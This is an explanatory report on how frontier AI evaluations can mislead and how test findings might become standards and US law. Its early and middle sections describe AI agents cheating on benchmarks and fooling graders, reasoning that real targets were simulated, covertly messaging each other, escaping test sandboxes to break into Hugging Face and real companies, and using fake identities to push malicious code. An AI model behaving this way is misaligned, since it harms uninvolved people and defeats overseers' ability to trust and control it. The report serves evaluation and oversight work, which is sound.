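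Some agents looked up the answers, either by searching the web for solutions to hacking puzzles or by looking at a later version of a program in which someone had already fixed the bug. Others fooled the automatic grader. One internal CAISI benchmark required agents to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some got credit for crashing the server with a generic attack. At least 4.8% of the runs on that benchmark succeeded this way. On two public benchmarks, no single kind of cheating accounted for more than 0.3% of runs. Rates that low would rarely change how two models rank, but they are minimums and come from models that are now at least a year old.

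Other testers have measured larger effects. According to NIST, models' performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked them from visiting Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, including many benchmarks. When researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, some leading models cheated most of the time, and more capable models generally cheated more.

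By contrast, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that all the models checked sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's hacking tests, but more capable ones didn't clearly do so more often. The institute thinks that training methods matter more. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how much cheating would have raised the score. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

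In June 2026, cheating by a model left one test without a usable result. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) was trying to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

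It isn't obvious which scoring rule METR should have preferred. A model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. In a hacking test, the shortcut may itself involve hacking, so excluding it from the score may discard evidence of what the model could do to someone else's computer.

### Test material in the training data

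A transcript may not show that a model saw the questions during training, because the model can just give the right answer. A gap between its scores on public and private tests is one clue. Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, which could mean that their training data included more of the public questions, or only that the private benchmarks test different skills.

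Testers can keep their questions secret, as NIST does on its new platform. But if they run a private benchmark on a developer's servers, they send the developer the questions and have to trust it not to keep them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test. Canada's AI safety institute recommends in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that testers disclose as much as possible, including the test's purpose, its method and the details of the model. It makes an exception for sensitive material such as jailbreaks and data on chemical weapons, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

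### Ability the testers didn't find

Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have given it a confusing prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. A test result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. The same limit applies to tests of how well a model resists attack, as the American institute's hijacking exercise showed.

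OpenAI found in July 2026 that testing agents separately can also understate what they could do together. During a hacking test, agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this took their abilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved.

Mistakes in the set-up can also hide a model's ability. UK AISI once ran a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve, and a low score on such a test doesn't measure the model's ability. Testers who run a model on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, may also compress or configure it badly, making it perform worse than the developer's version.

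### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. It may also behave worse, because it treats the people and computers it is attacking as part of an exercise. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on real people during a UK AISI test. They put the model in simulated copies of that test, where it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This happened to be true in the copies, so these cases alone show bad reasoning more than bad intentions. More worryingly, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack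 would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

They therefore recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that concludes from weak evidence that a test is a simulation could conclude the same about real work.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on recognising the evaluation might not. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing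 misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### A product that changes after the test

UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and OpenAI then changed them, so the published finding no longer quite described what customers had. The new safeguards were probably stronger, but a developer could also weaken a filter after a good result, for example because customers complained that it blocked harmless requests.

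Results from tests with the safeguards off are even less representative of the product. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported UK AISI's caution that its hacking results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into surrounding infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

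Retesting after release helps, but each result is valid only until the next change. Testers also need to examine the whole product, including its filters and tools. After an international meeting in San Diego, the AI Security Institute reported that testing bodies agreed such systems need evaluation but had no established method for it.

### International guidance and its limits

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first statement of good practice. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to keep questions or answers private where possible, run each task several times, report the uncertainty in the results, and read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. It also recommends recording the exact version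 of the model, who ran it, and whether its safeguards were on.

Its most specific advice is for testers who adjust their prompts to get the best performance out of a model. If they score the model on the same tasks they used to adjust the prompts, the prompts may suit only those tasks, which inflates the result. The guidance suggests trying ideas on a handful of tasks, refining them on 70–80% of the tasks, and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

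This can leave very few tasks to score. Cybench, a common hacking benchmark, has 40 tasks, so the final score would depend on about ten. If a model solved five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks would be about 19% to 81%. Running the same ten tasks many times would show how reliably the model solves them, but not how well it would do on other tasks. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and testers with a small benchmark may do better to find more tasks.

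A confidence interval also leaves out errors that affect every run. When METR counted cheating as failure, its interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours. Both estimates from other scoring rules fell outside that range. A reader who saw only the interval would have greatly underestimated how uncertain METR was.

Transcript review can catch cheating and broken tasks, but it is slow, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has only about a 26% chance of finding any cheating. Testers therefore use other AI models to scan the transcripts. These scanners also miss cases, so people have to check them against a sample. Asking the tested model whether it cheated doesn't work well either. In UK AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as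 wrong less than half the time.

The guidance covers only the part of security testing that involves running existing tests a computer can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out studies of how much a model helps a person do a task, which CAISSI covers in its own draft. It largely excludes tests of AI agents, although the network plans to give them particular attention next.

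Even a sound test can mislead the public if the developer controls what the tester may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the review would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government tester may also face political pressure.

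### UK AISI's agents and the open-source project

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system that was running a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to find hidden information in a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents targeted real people or organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

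In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run malicious code. Agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

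UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting real-world harm. It admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. About one in five Mythos 5 runs included an action of this kind, but that isn't a good estimate of what the model would do elsewhere, because most of the activity came from one agent, later agents built on its work, and customers can't buy the model in that configuration.

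In its explanation, the institute acknowledges several mistakes of its own. Some prompts wrongly implied that the agent couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and the institute didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. In October, AISI (2026) also investigated the model's contribution, because a well-behaved model would have respected the limits of the task even in a badly designed test.

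### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began with one of the company's own tests, but government testers commonly use the same method, running a hacking benchmark with safeguards reduced. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the test environment gave the agents no direct internet access. The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

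The agents gained full control of one Hugging Face server, ran code on dozens of others, and obtained some private data and login details. They copied private test data into a public dataset and used accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents four days later.

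OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. In early July, the security team dealt with a related outage, but those in charge didn't know about the messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI wasn't using its tools for monitoring agents' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

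The break-in didn't improve the test scores. Most of the agents had already cheated to get an answer, and OpenAI's grader didn't check how they got it. They continued because a public description of the benchmark mentioned a stricter check.

### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open.

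In four of the runs, the made-up company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real one. Claude took login details from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour and gave Claude a security firm's login details. In the last run, it scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into a company's online application. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

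The incidents involved three models, which behaved differently when they found evidence that the targets were real. The oldest continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but again concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents can't establish a trend, particularly since each model faced a different situation.

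Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who did a few hundred runs might never see such a case. Developers and governments do far more, and each intrusion can affect people who never agreed to take part.

### What changed afterwards

Tasks that agents couldn't solve contributed to the incidents at all three organisations. Before the incident at OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its benchmark. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Checking that every task has a solution would reduce agents' temptation to look elsewhere and make the scores more meaningful. It wouldn't fix the problem completely, because some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

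UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and revised how it designs tests. On 1 October it said it could resume most of its work.

OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the activity and paused a type of training on its newest models. It now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models in every test that gives them tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

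Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check that each task is solvable, and monitor runs live. Testers should also instruct the model not to use the internet rather than tell it that it has no access, which may turn out to be false.

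These precautions may make the tests less informative. A real attacker has internet access and no monitor that ends the attack after the first suspicious step. A model might do worse in a sealed environment than outside it, so the test could make it look safer than it is. UK AISI is trying to keep its tests realistic by allowing limited, controlled connections. Anthropic says it will consider internet access for particular tests if it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

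### Reduced safeguards and stored weaknesses

Each outside tester with access to a model with reduced or disabled safeguards is another way thieves could reach it. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2026 that a small group allegedly got into Claude Mythos Preview through an outside company on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating.

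The danger depends on how the tester gets access to the model. METR used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails through a connection to OpenAI, so OpenAI could cut off an intruder. If a tester held the model's parameters and someone stole them, the developer couldn't get them back.

Testers also collect knowledge of weaknesses that developers haven't fixed. UK AISI and CAISI hold the successful attacks from the public hijacking competitions, including some that worked on several companies' models. Tests of a model's hacking skill can also reveal flaws in ordinary software. OpenAI's tests did, and it reported the flaws to the software's maker. A government may be slower to report a flaw that its intelligence agencies could use against foreign systems, which would leave everyone who runs the software exposed for longer. A fixed deadline for reporting flaws would reduce this risk, but outsiders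 couldn't check whether the government had met it if the test was classified.

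## How does a test finding become a technical standard?

A private report helps only the developer that receives it, while a technical standard can also reach companies the testers have never dealt with. To write a standard, someone has to turn a finding about one system into a requirement that makes sense for many. Agent hijacking is a useful example because security researchers described it publicly in early 2023, so standards bodies have had nearly four years to work on it. NIST now has a vocabulary for it, a public test and draft guidance on testing, but has set no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

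### From a finding to a shared test

People first have to agree on what the weakness is. If one company calls the email attack a jailbreak and another calls it malware, a rule about jailbreaks will mean different things to them. OWASP, a volunteer organisation that lists common software weaknesses, put prompt injection at the top of its 2023 list for applications built on language models. NIST publishes a more detailed taxonomy that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life when the attack happens.

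The newest edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a November draft with four co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, UK AISI and the company ElevenLabs. NIST (2026) said in its announcement that the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and includes a new index of them. With the index, people writing a later standard can cite a specific attack instead of defining it themselves.

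NIST credits the draft to a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, and doesn't name a particular test in the summary. The hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported may have informed the draft, because Hamin and UK AISI's Xander Davies, who are both listed on the draft, also worked on the competition. People who had studied thousands of successful attacks therefore helped to classify them. Outsiders can't easily trace findings that reach a document through its authors.

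The next step is to settle on a test that other people can repeat. The U.S. AI Safety Institute started with AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich created, and adapted it to run on Inspect, the British testing software. Most of the bug fixes in the institute's version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, also went into the original, so testers who used only the original got them too.

Companies can write tests too. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark through a partnership with CAISSI, to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so a standard that used one of its tests would need strict rules on who could see the questions.

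### Do two laboratories get the same result?

Suppose two laboratories each attack the same agent 300 times, and the true success rate is 10%. Their results will often differ by a few percentage points through chance alone, so rates of 8% and 12% are no cause for concern. If one laboratory gets 5% and the other 15%, they are probably not running the same test.

When two laboratories get different results from testing the same agent for hijacking, the most likely reason is that one has better attackers. The American institute's 2025 exercise showed that better attacks can make the same agent look far less secure, so two laboratories could follow the same written procedure and get very different results. Using the same list of attacks would bring their results closer, but those results would then show little more than the agent's resistance to that list.

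Smaller differences are easier to remove if the first laboratory records its exact set-up, as the international network's guidance advises. CAISI released its own draft on benchmark testing in January 2026 and acknowledged in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

### Who writes the document, and how long it takes

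NIST drafts its own guidelines, asks the public for comments and publishes a final version. The public had 39 days to comment on the November taxonomy and has 90 days to comment on CAISSI's draft on uplift. Revision can take much longer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft on managing misuse risk in July 2024 and was collecting comments on a second draft until March 2025 (*Guidelines*, 2024).

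An international standard needs broader agreement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which experts from national standards bodies write the drafts. To pass the main vote, a draft needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years to develop. After publication, ISO reviews the text at least every five years.

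Some standards are written faster. The British government published a draft code of practice on AI cyber security in May 2024. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a full European standard around the end of that year. The code was probably easier to agree on because it mostly lists steps for organisations to take, such as testing a system's security before release, without setting how well the system must perform.

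The stages have overlapped for hijacking. NIST's taxonomy already covered indirect prompt injection in January 2024, a year before the American institute published its test. CAISI asked the public about agent security in January 2026, and NIST was revising its definitions of the attacks again that November.

### Process, method and result

A standard can require a developer to follow a process, use a test method or achieve a result. A developer can meet any of these requirements and still sell an insecure agent.

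| Type of requirement | Example for the email agent | How an insecure agent could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Test for hijacking before release and record what you did about the findings | The developer runs a weak test |
| Test method | Run these attacks on these tasks, with 25 attempts at each, and report the success rate | The developer reports a high rate |
| Result | Keep the success rate on that test below 1% | The developer trains the agent to resist only those attacks |

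AI standards have mostly been about process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI through policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An auditor can certify a company under it without measuring how often attackers can hijack the company's AI agent.

This is partly a practical choice. A chatbot, an email agent and a program that reads X-rays can all follow the same risk-management process, but they need different tests and different limits. Auditors know how to check records, but few laboratories can run a good hijacking test. Companies also help write these standards, and they are unlikely to support a limit that their own products would fail.

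Process requirements also have an advantage, since a rule to test against current attacks stays useful when the attacks change. However, a company can carry out every step and still have a poor product. Whether AI standards achieve their aims is an open question. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards* (Lane, 2026), published by NIST, discusses how one might find out.

### The arithmetic of a pass mark

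Suppose a standard required that attacks on the email agent succeed less than 1% of the time. A laboratory can't measure the true rate exactly, but it can rule out high ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The laboratory then finds the value of *p* at which a clean run, meaning one with no successful attack, would be only 5% likely:

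(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean attempts, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Limit on the success rate | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
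| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one attack gets through, the laboratory needs 473 attempts in total to show that the attack success rate is below 1%. If two get through, it needs 628.

Requiring a clean run is harsh on developers. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, would complete 299 attempts without a success only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its true rate would have to be about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A longer test that tolerates a few successes would be fairer but cost more.

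Retakes create the opposite problem. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% should fail, and has only a 5% chance of passing a single test. If its developer can run the test 20 times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. A standard with a pass mark therefore has to limit retakes or make developers report every run.

The attempts also have to be independent. A laboratory might reach 300 attempts by running 30 attacks ten times each. If each attack either always works on this agent or never does, the repeats add no information. The laboratory has in effect made 30 attempts and can claim only that the rate is below about 10%.

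### Attackers who adapt

Even 300 different attacks support the 1% claim only if future attacks resemble a random sample of the same kind. A real attacker chooses.

If an attacker could send 10,000 different texts to the agent, and 20 of them work every time, a laboratory that tests 300 at random will miss all 20 about 55% of the time. It can then correctly report that fewer than 1% of the texts work, but this shows only that working texts are rare. An attacker can still revise one text until it works, then send it to every company that uses the agent, and it will succeed every time.

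A standard could count attackers instead of attempts. For example, it could require a laboratory to give several independent red teams 40 hours each and record whether any of them succeeds. If ten teams all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of similar teams would succeed. To bring that figure below 10%, 29 teams would all have to fail, which would take 1,160 hours of expert work, and the laboratory might have to repeat the test for the next version of the model. The result would not apply to more skilled teams.

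For misuse, a rule that no expert team may be able to break a system's safeguards could also be impossible to meet at present, since UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. It would be more realistic to require that breaking them take at least a set number of hours, but laboratories would first have to agree on how skilled the attackers should be.

### CAISSI's draft on uplift

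In November 2026 CAISSI released NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on how to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what its user could do without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It deals with what a model does for its user, so the hijacking results have no obvious place in it.

Researchers commonly measure uplift with a randomised trial. Suppose 20 of 50 volunteers succeed at a laboratory-planning task with a model, and 12 of 50 succeed with only a search engine. The estimated uplift is 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 34 points. Although the estimate is large, a trial with 100 people can't rule out that the model had no effect.

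A larger sample won't solve the trial's other difficulties. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies. The models can change during a study, and so can what people in the comparison group can do without them. Participants differ in how well they use AI, and they get better with practice. Proposed remedies include standard libraries of tasks and recording each version of the test set-up. With both, a second team could repeat a trial and learn whether a different result came from the model or from the test.

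Uplift would work poorly as a pass mark even if everyone measured it the same way. A model can score below the limit because it doesn't help with the task, or because the comparison group already had good tools. As ordinary tools improve, the same model will show less uplift even though the danger from its users has not fallen.

### The agent standards initiative

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 with other parts of NIST, the National Science Foundation and other federal partners. Executive Gov's *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* lists promoting industry-led standards as one of the initiative's three priorities. CAISI therefore organises the work and supplies evidence more than it writes the final rules.

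The consultation began quickly, with three deadlines within a month (Pillsbury, 2026): 9 March for comments on agent security, 20 March for submissions to the listening sessions and 2 April for comments on a paper about agents' digital identity. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised financial institutions to take part early, before the standards influenced what buyers and supervisors expect. The advice is sensible for a bank with a compliance department, but as a result the companies with the most staff are likely to supply most of the evidence.

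MeriTalk reported that CAISI asked people who build and use agents for concrete examples and case studies. It also asked about models that cause harm without any attacker, for example by pursuing the wrong goal. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, responded by recommending more work on models that recognise when someone is testing them. A standard for hijacking tests would need that work too, because an agent that behaves well only in tests could pass.

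The clearest documented link between findings is in CAISI's account of the public hijacking competition, where NIST refers back to the 2025 exercise and to the evaluation that found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than American ones. These documents connect one test to another, but they don't yet connect the tests to a requirement. Standards bodies could make that connection by publishing a short note with each requirement, naming the findings behind it.

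### Frameworks without a fixed test

NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. It groups an organisation's work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. It appeared about a month before researchers publicly described indirect prompt injection, so it could not have drawn on the tests of that attack.

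On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The announcement's illustration shows the same four headings. NIST could use the revision to point organisations to specific hijacking tests, which did not exist when the first version was written.

Another 2026 draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments instead of a fixed set of tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A hospital could test whether its email agent leaks patient records, while a bank could test whether a planted message can start a payment. Each would learn more about its own risks than it would from a general benchmark, but they couldn't readily compare their results, and a regulator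 couldn't apply one limit to both.

### How fixed tests age

Hijacking tests show how quickly a fixed list of attacks can become outdated. The AgentDojo hijacking test appeared in June 2024. Seven months later, the strongest existing attack succeeded against an upgraded Claude model only 11% of the time. Under a standard that used those attacks and set a limit of 15%, the agent would have passed while new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. By July 2026, none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's test. ISO would need about three years to write a standard around such a list, and might not review it for another five.

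Putting a test into a standard could make the test outdated sooner, because developers would have more reason to train against the listed attacks if passing helped them win customers. This wouldn't be dishonest, since training a model against every published attack is part of a security team's job.

The usual response is to keep changing the test questions. A standard could require a laboratory to draw fresh attacks from a private collection, much as NIST's evaluation platform uses exclusive data. The collection would have to stay private even when the model runs on its developer's computers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

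Changing the questions makes scores harder to compare from year to year, as with the hijacking competitions. Testers can correct for this by repeating a few secret questions and using a statistical model like the one CAISI applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro. In February 2026 NIST published guidance on such models, which can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if testers specify them correctly, according to Executive Gov. The method works less well for attacks than for school exams, because an attack can become harder to use once developers learn to block it.

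A second reply is to make certificates expire. Even the two-year certificates in NIST's encryption programme would last too long for AI agents, so a certificate could instead expire when the developer changes the model or its filters, or when someone publishes a working attack. The risk of losing a certificate to a published attack would give developers a strong incentive to fix weaknesses quickly. But competitors and extortionists could also use this rule to get a certificate cancelled, so the standards body would need to confirm that each attack works before the certificate expires.

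Finally, a standard can define the test method and leave the pass mark to someone else. For Virginia's law on police face recognition, NIST supplied the measurement and the legislature set the pass mark. If a regulator or a large buyer sets the pass mark for AI agents, it can raise it as defences improve without reopening negotiations over the standard. It can also lower it under pressure from suppliers, and others will notice only if the pass mark is published.

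## How does a technical standard become binding in United States law?

A standard can define a hijacking test and set a pass mark without obliging anyone to take the test. Only a legislature, an agency or a buyer can require the test. In the United States they can do so in several ways, which differ in whom they bind and how easy the requirement is to update.

### The legal routes

The most direct way is to state the requirement in a statute. Virginia's law on police face recognition refers to NIST's tests and sets the 98% mark itself. In 2008, Congress similarly required toys to meet a safety standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. Under the same law, when ASTM revises the standard, the new edition becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides within 90 days that the change doesn't make toys safer.

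Congress can also let an agency write the rules. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, which may cite an outside standard instead of copying it out, a practice called incorporation by reference. The rule covers only the edition it cites, so a revision has no force until the agency amends the rule. In 2003 the highway safety agency replaced the 1977 edition of an industry standard for car windows with the 1996 edition. An AI hijacking test would be useless long before such an update arrived. No agency has a general power to set security rules for AI models, so Congress would first have to grant that power.

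The encryption standard FIPS 140 binds federal agencies directly. NIST drafts each FIPS, the Secretary of Commerce approves it, and federal law then requires agencies to follow it. Agencies have had no power to waive these standards since 2002. Vendors aren't legally required to comply, but they can't sell to agencies unless they do. A FIPS on hijacking would cover an email agent at the Department of Agriculture but not one at a private hospital. It also wouldn't cover national security systems, which follow separate rules.

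A contract can make official advice binding. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 recommends ways to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Defense Department contracts require companies that handle this information to follow those recommendations, and the government can sue for fraud if a company lies about its compliance.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 extends this approach to AI. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that section 1513 requires the department to write a security framework for AI covering data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. The department must then amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that AI contractors follow the framework. It must also weigh the security benefits against the effects of slowing AI down, so it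 could choose to require little of contractors.

A state can instead protect companies that follow a standard. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to incite self-harm or crime. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through red-teaming, or through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. The act refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, so NIST can change what qualifies for protection without a vote by the Texas legislature. But a company doesn't violate the act merely by having an insecure email agent, so this protection gives it little reason to make the agent harder to hijack.

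Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further. It required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and gave a defence to companies that followed NIST's risk framework and found and corrected their own violations. Legislators postponed the act, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law that mainly requires notices and explanations. The new law drops the risk-management duties that had given NIST's framework a legal role. Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches is a better model for security. It gives companies a defence against some lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework such as NIST's.

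### The preference for private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 limits which tests an agency can choose when it regulates AI. It tells agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Under the White House's Circular A-119, such bodies are open to interested parties, balance competing interests, allow appeals and decide by general agreement. The policy saves agencies the cost of writing their own standards and spares companies from meeting two sets of requirements for the same product.

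The preference for consensus standards could weaken a rule on hijacking. NIST's guidelines are not consensus standards, however many comments they receive, because NIST decides the final wording. ISO/IEC 42001 is a consensus standard, but it contains no hijacking test. An agency that preferred CAISI's tests would have to explain why no consensus standard would suffice. It could make a good case, but it would still need evidence that laboratories can run those tests consistently.

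### The TEST AI Act

Supporters of government testbeds want them to supply that evidence. Congress has considered three versions of the TEST AI Act, each with a different purpose.

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) originally would have required NIST to set up testbeds to examine both misuse and vulnerabilities to attack. The testing was also meant to support federal oversight of commercial AI. In December 2024, the Commerce Committee replaced this text with a seven-year pilot programme focused on systems that federal agencies used or might use. The new text listed "cyber, data, and network vulnerabilities" and covered both red-teaming and blue-teaming. It defined blue-teaming as evaluating a system's weaknesses and advising its owner on how to reduce them. The bill expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

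Encode, an advocacy group, argued that the 2024 version of the bill might reduce cyber, data and misuse vulnerabilities through better standards and security tools. It particularly liked the blue-teaming, because red-teaming alone leaves companies with a list of problems. This hope was reasonable, but no evidence from a working programme supported it, and the bill has since lost some of the features that Encode's argument relied on.

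Five senators introduced the current version of the bill in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and it was referred to the Commerce Committee. This version no longer mentions red-teaming, blue-teaming or misuse. It would create a pilot programme to test whether testbeds are a practical way to develop measurement standards for AI systems that federal agencies use. Security is one of eight subjects the bill lists, which also include reliability, privacy and bias.

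The bill sets out a sequence of steps:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce and Energy Departments sign an agreement to share laboratories and staff.
2. Within 90 days of that agreement, the Commerce Secretary appoints a working group of up to ten people from government, companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran can't serve.
3. Within a year, the working group develops a strategy that says which measurement standards are needed and which systems they should cover first. The Commerce Secretary publishes it.
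4. Within two years of enactment, NIST develops testbeds that follow the strategy.
5. Within 180 days of completing the first demonstration and the measurement standards from it, NIST reports to Congress.

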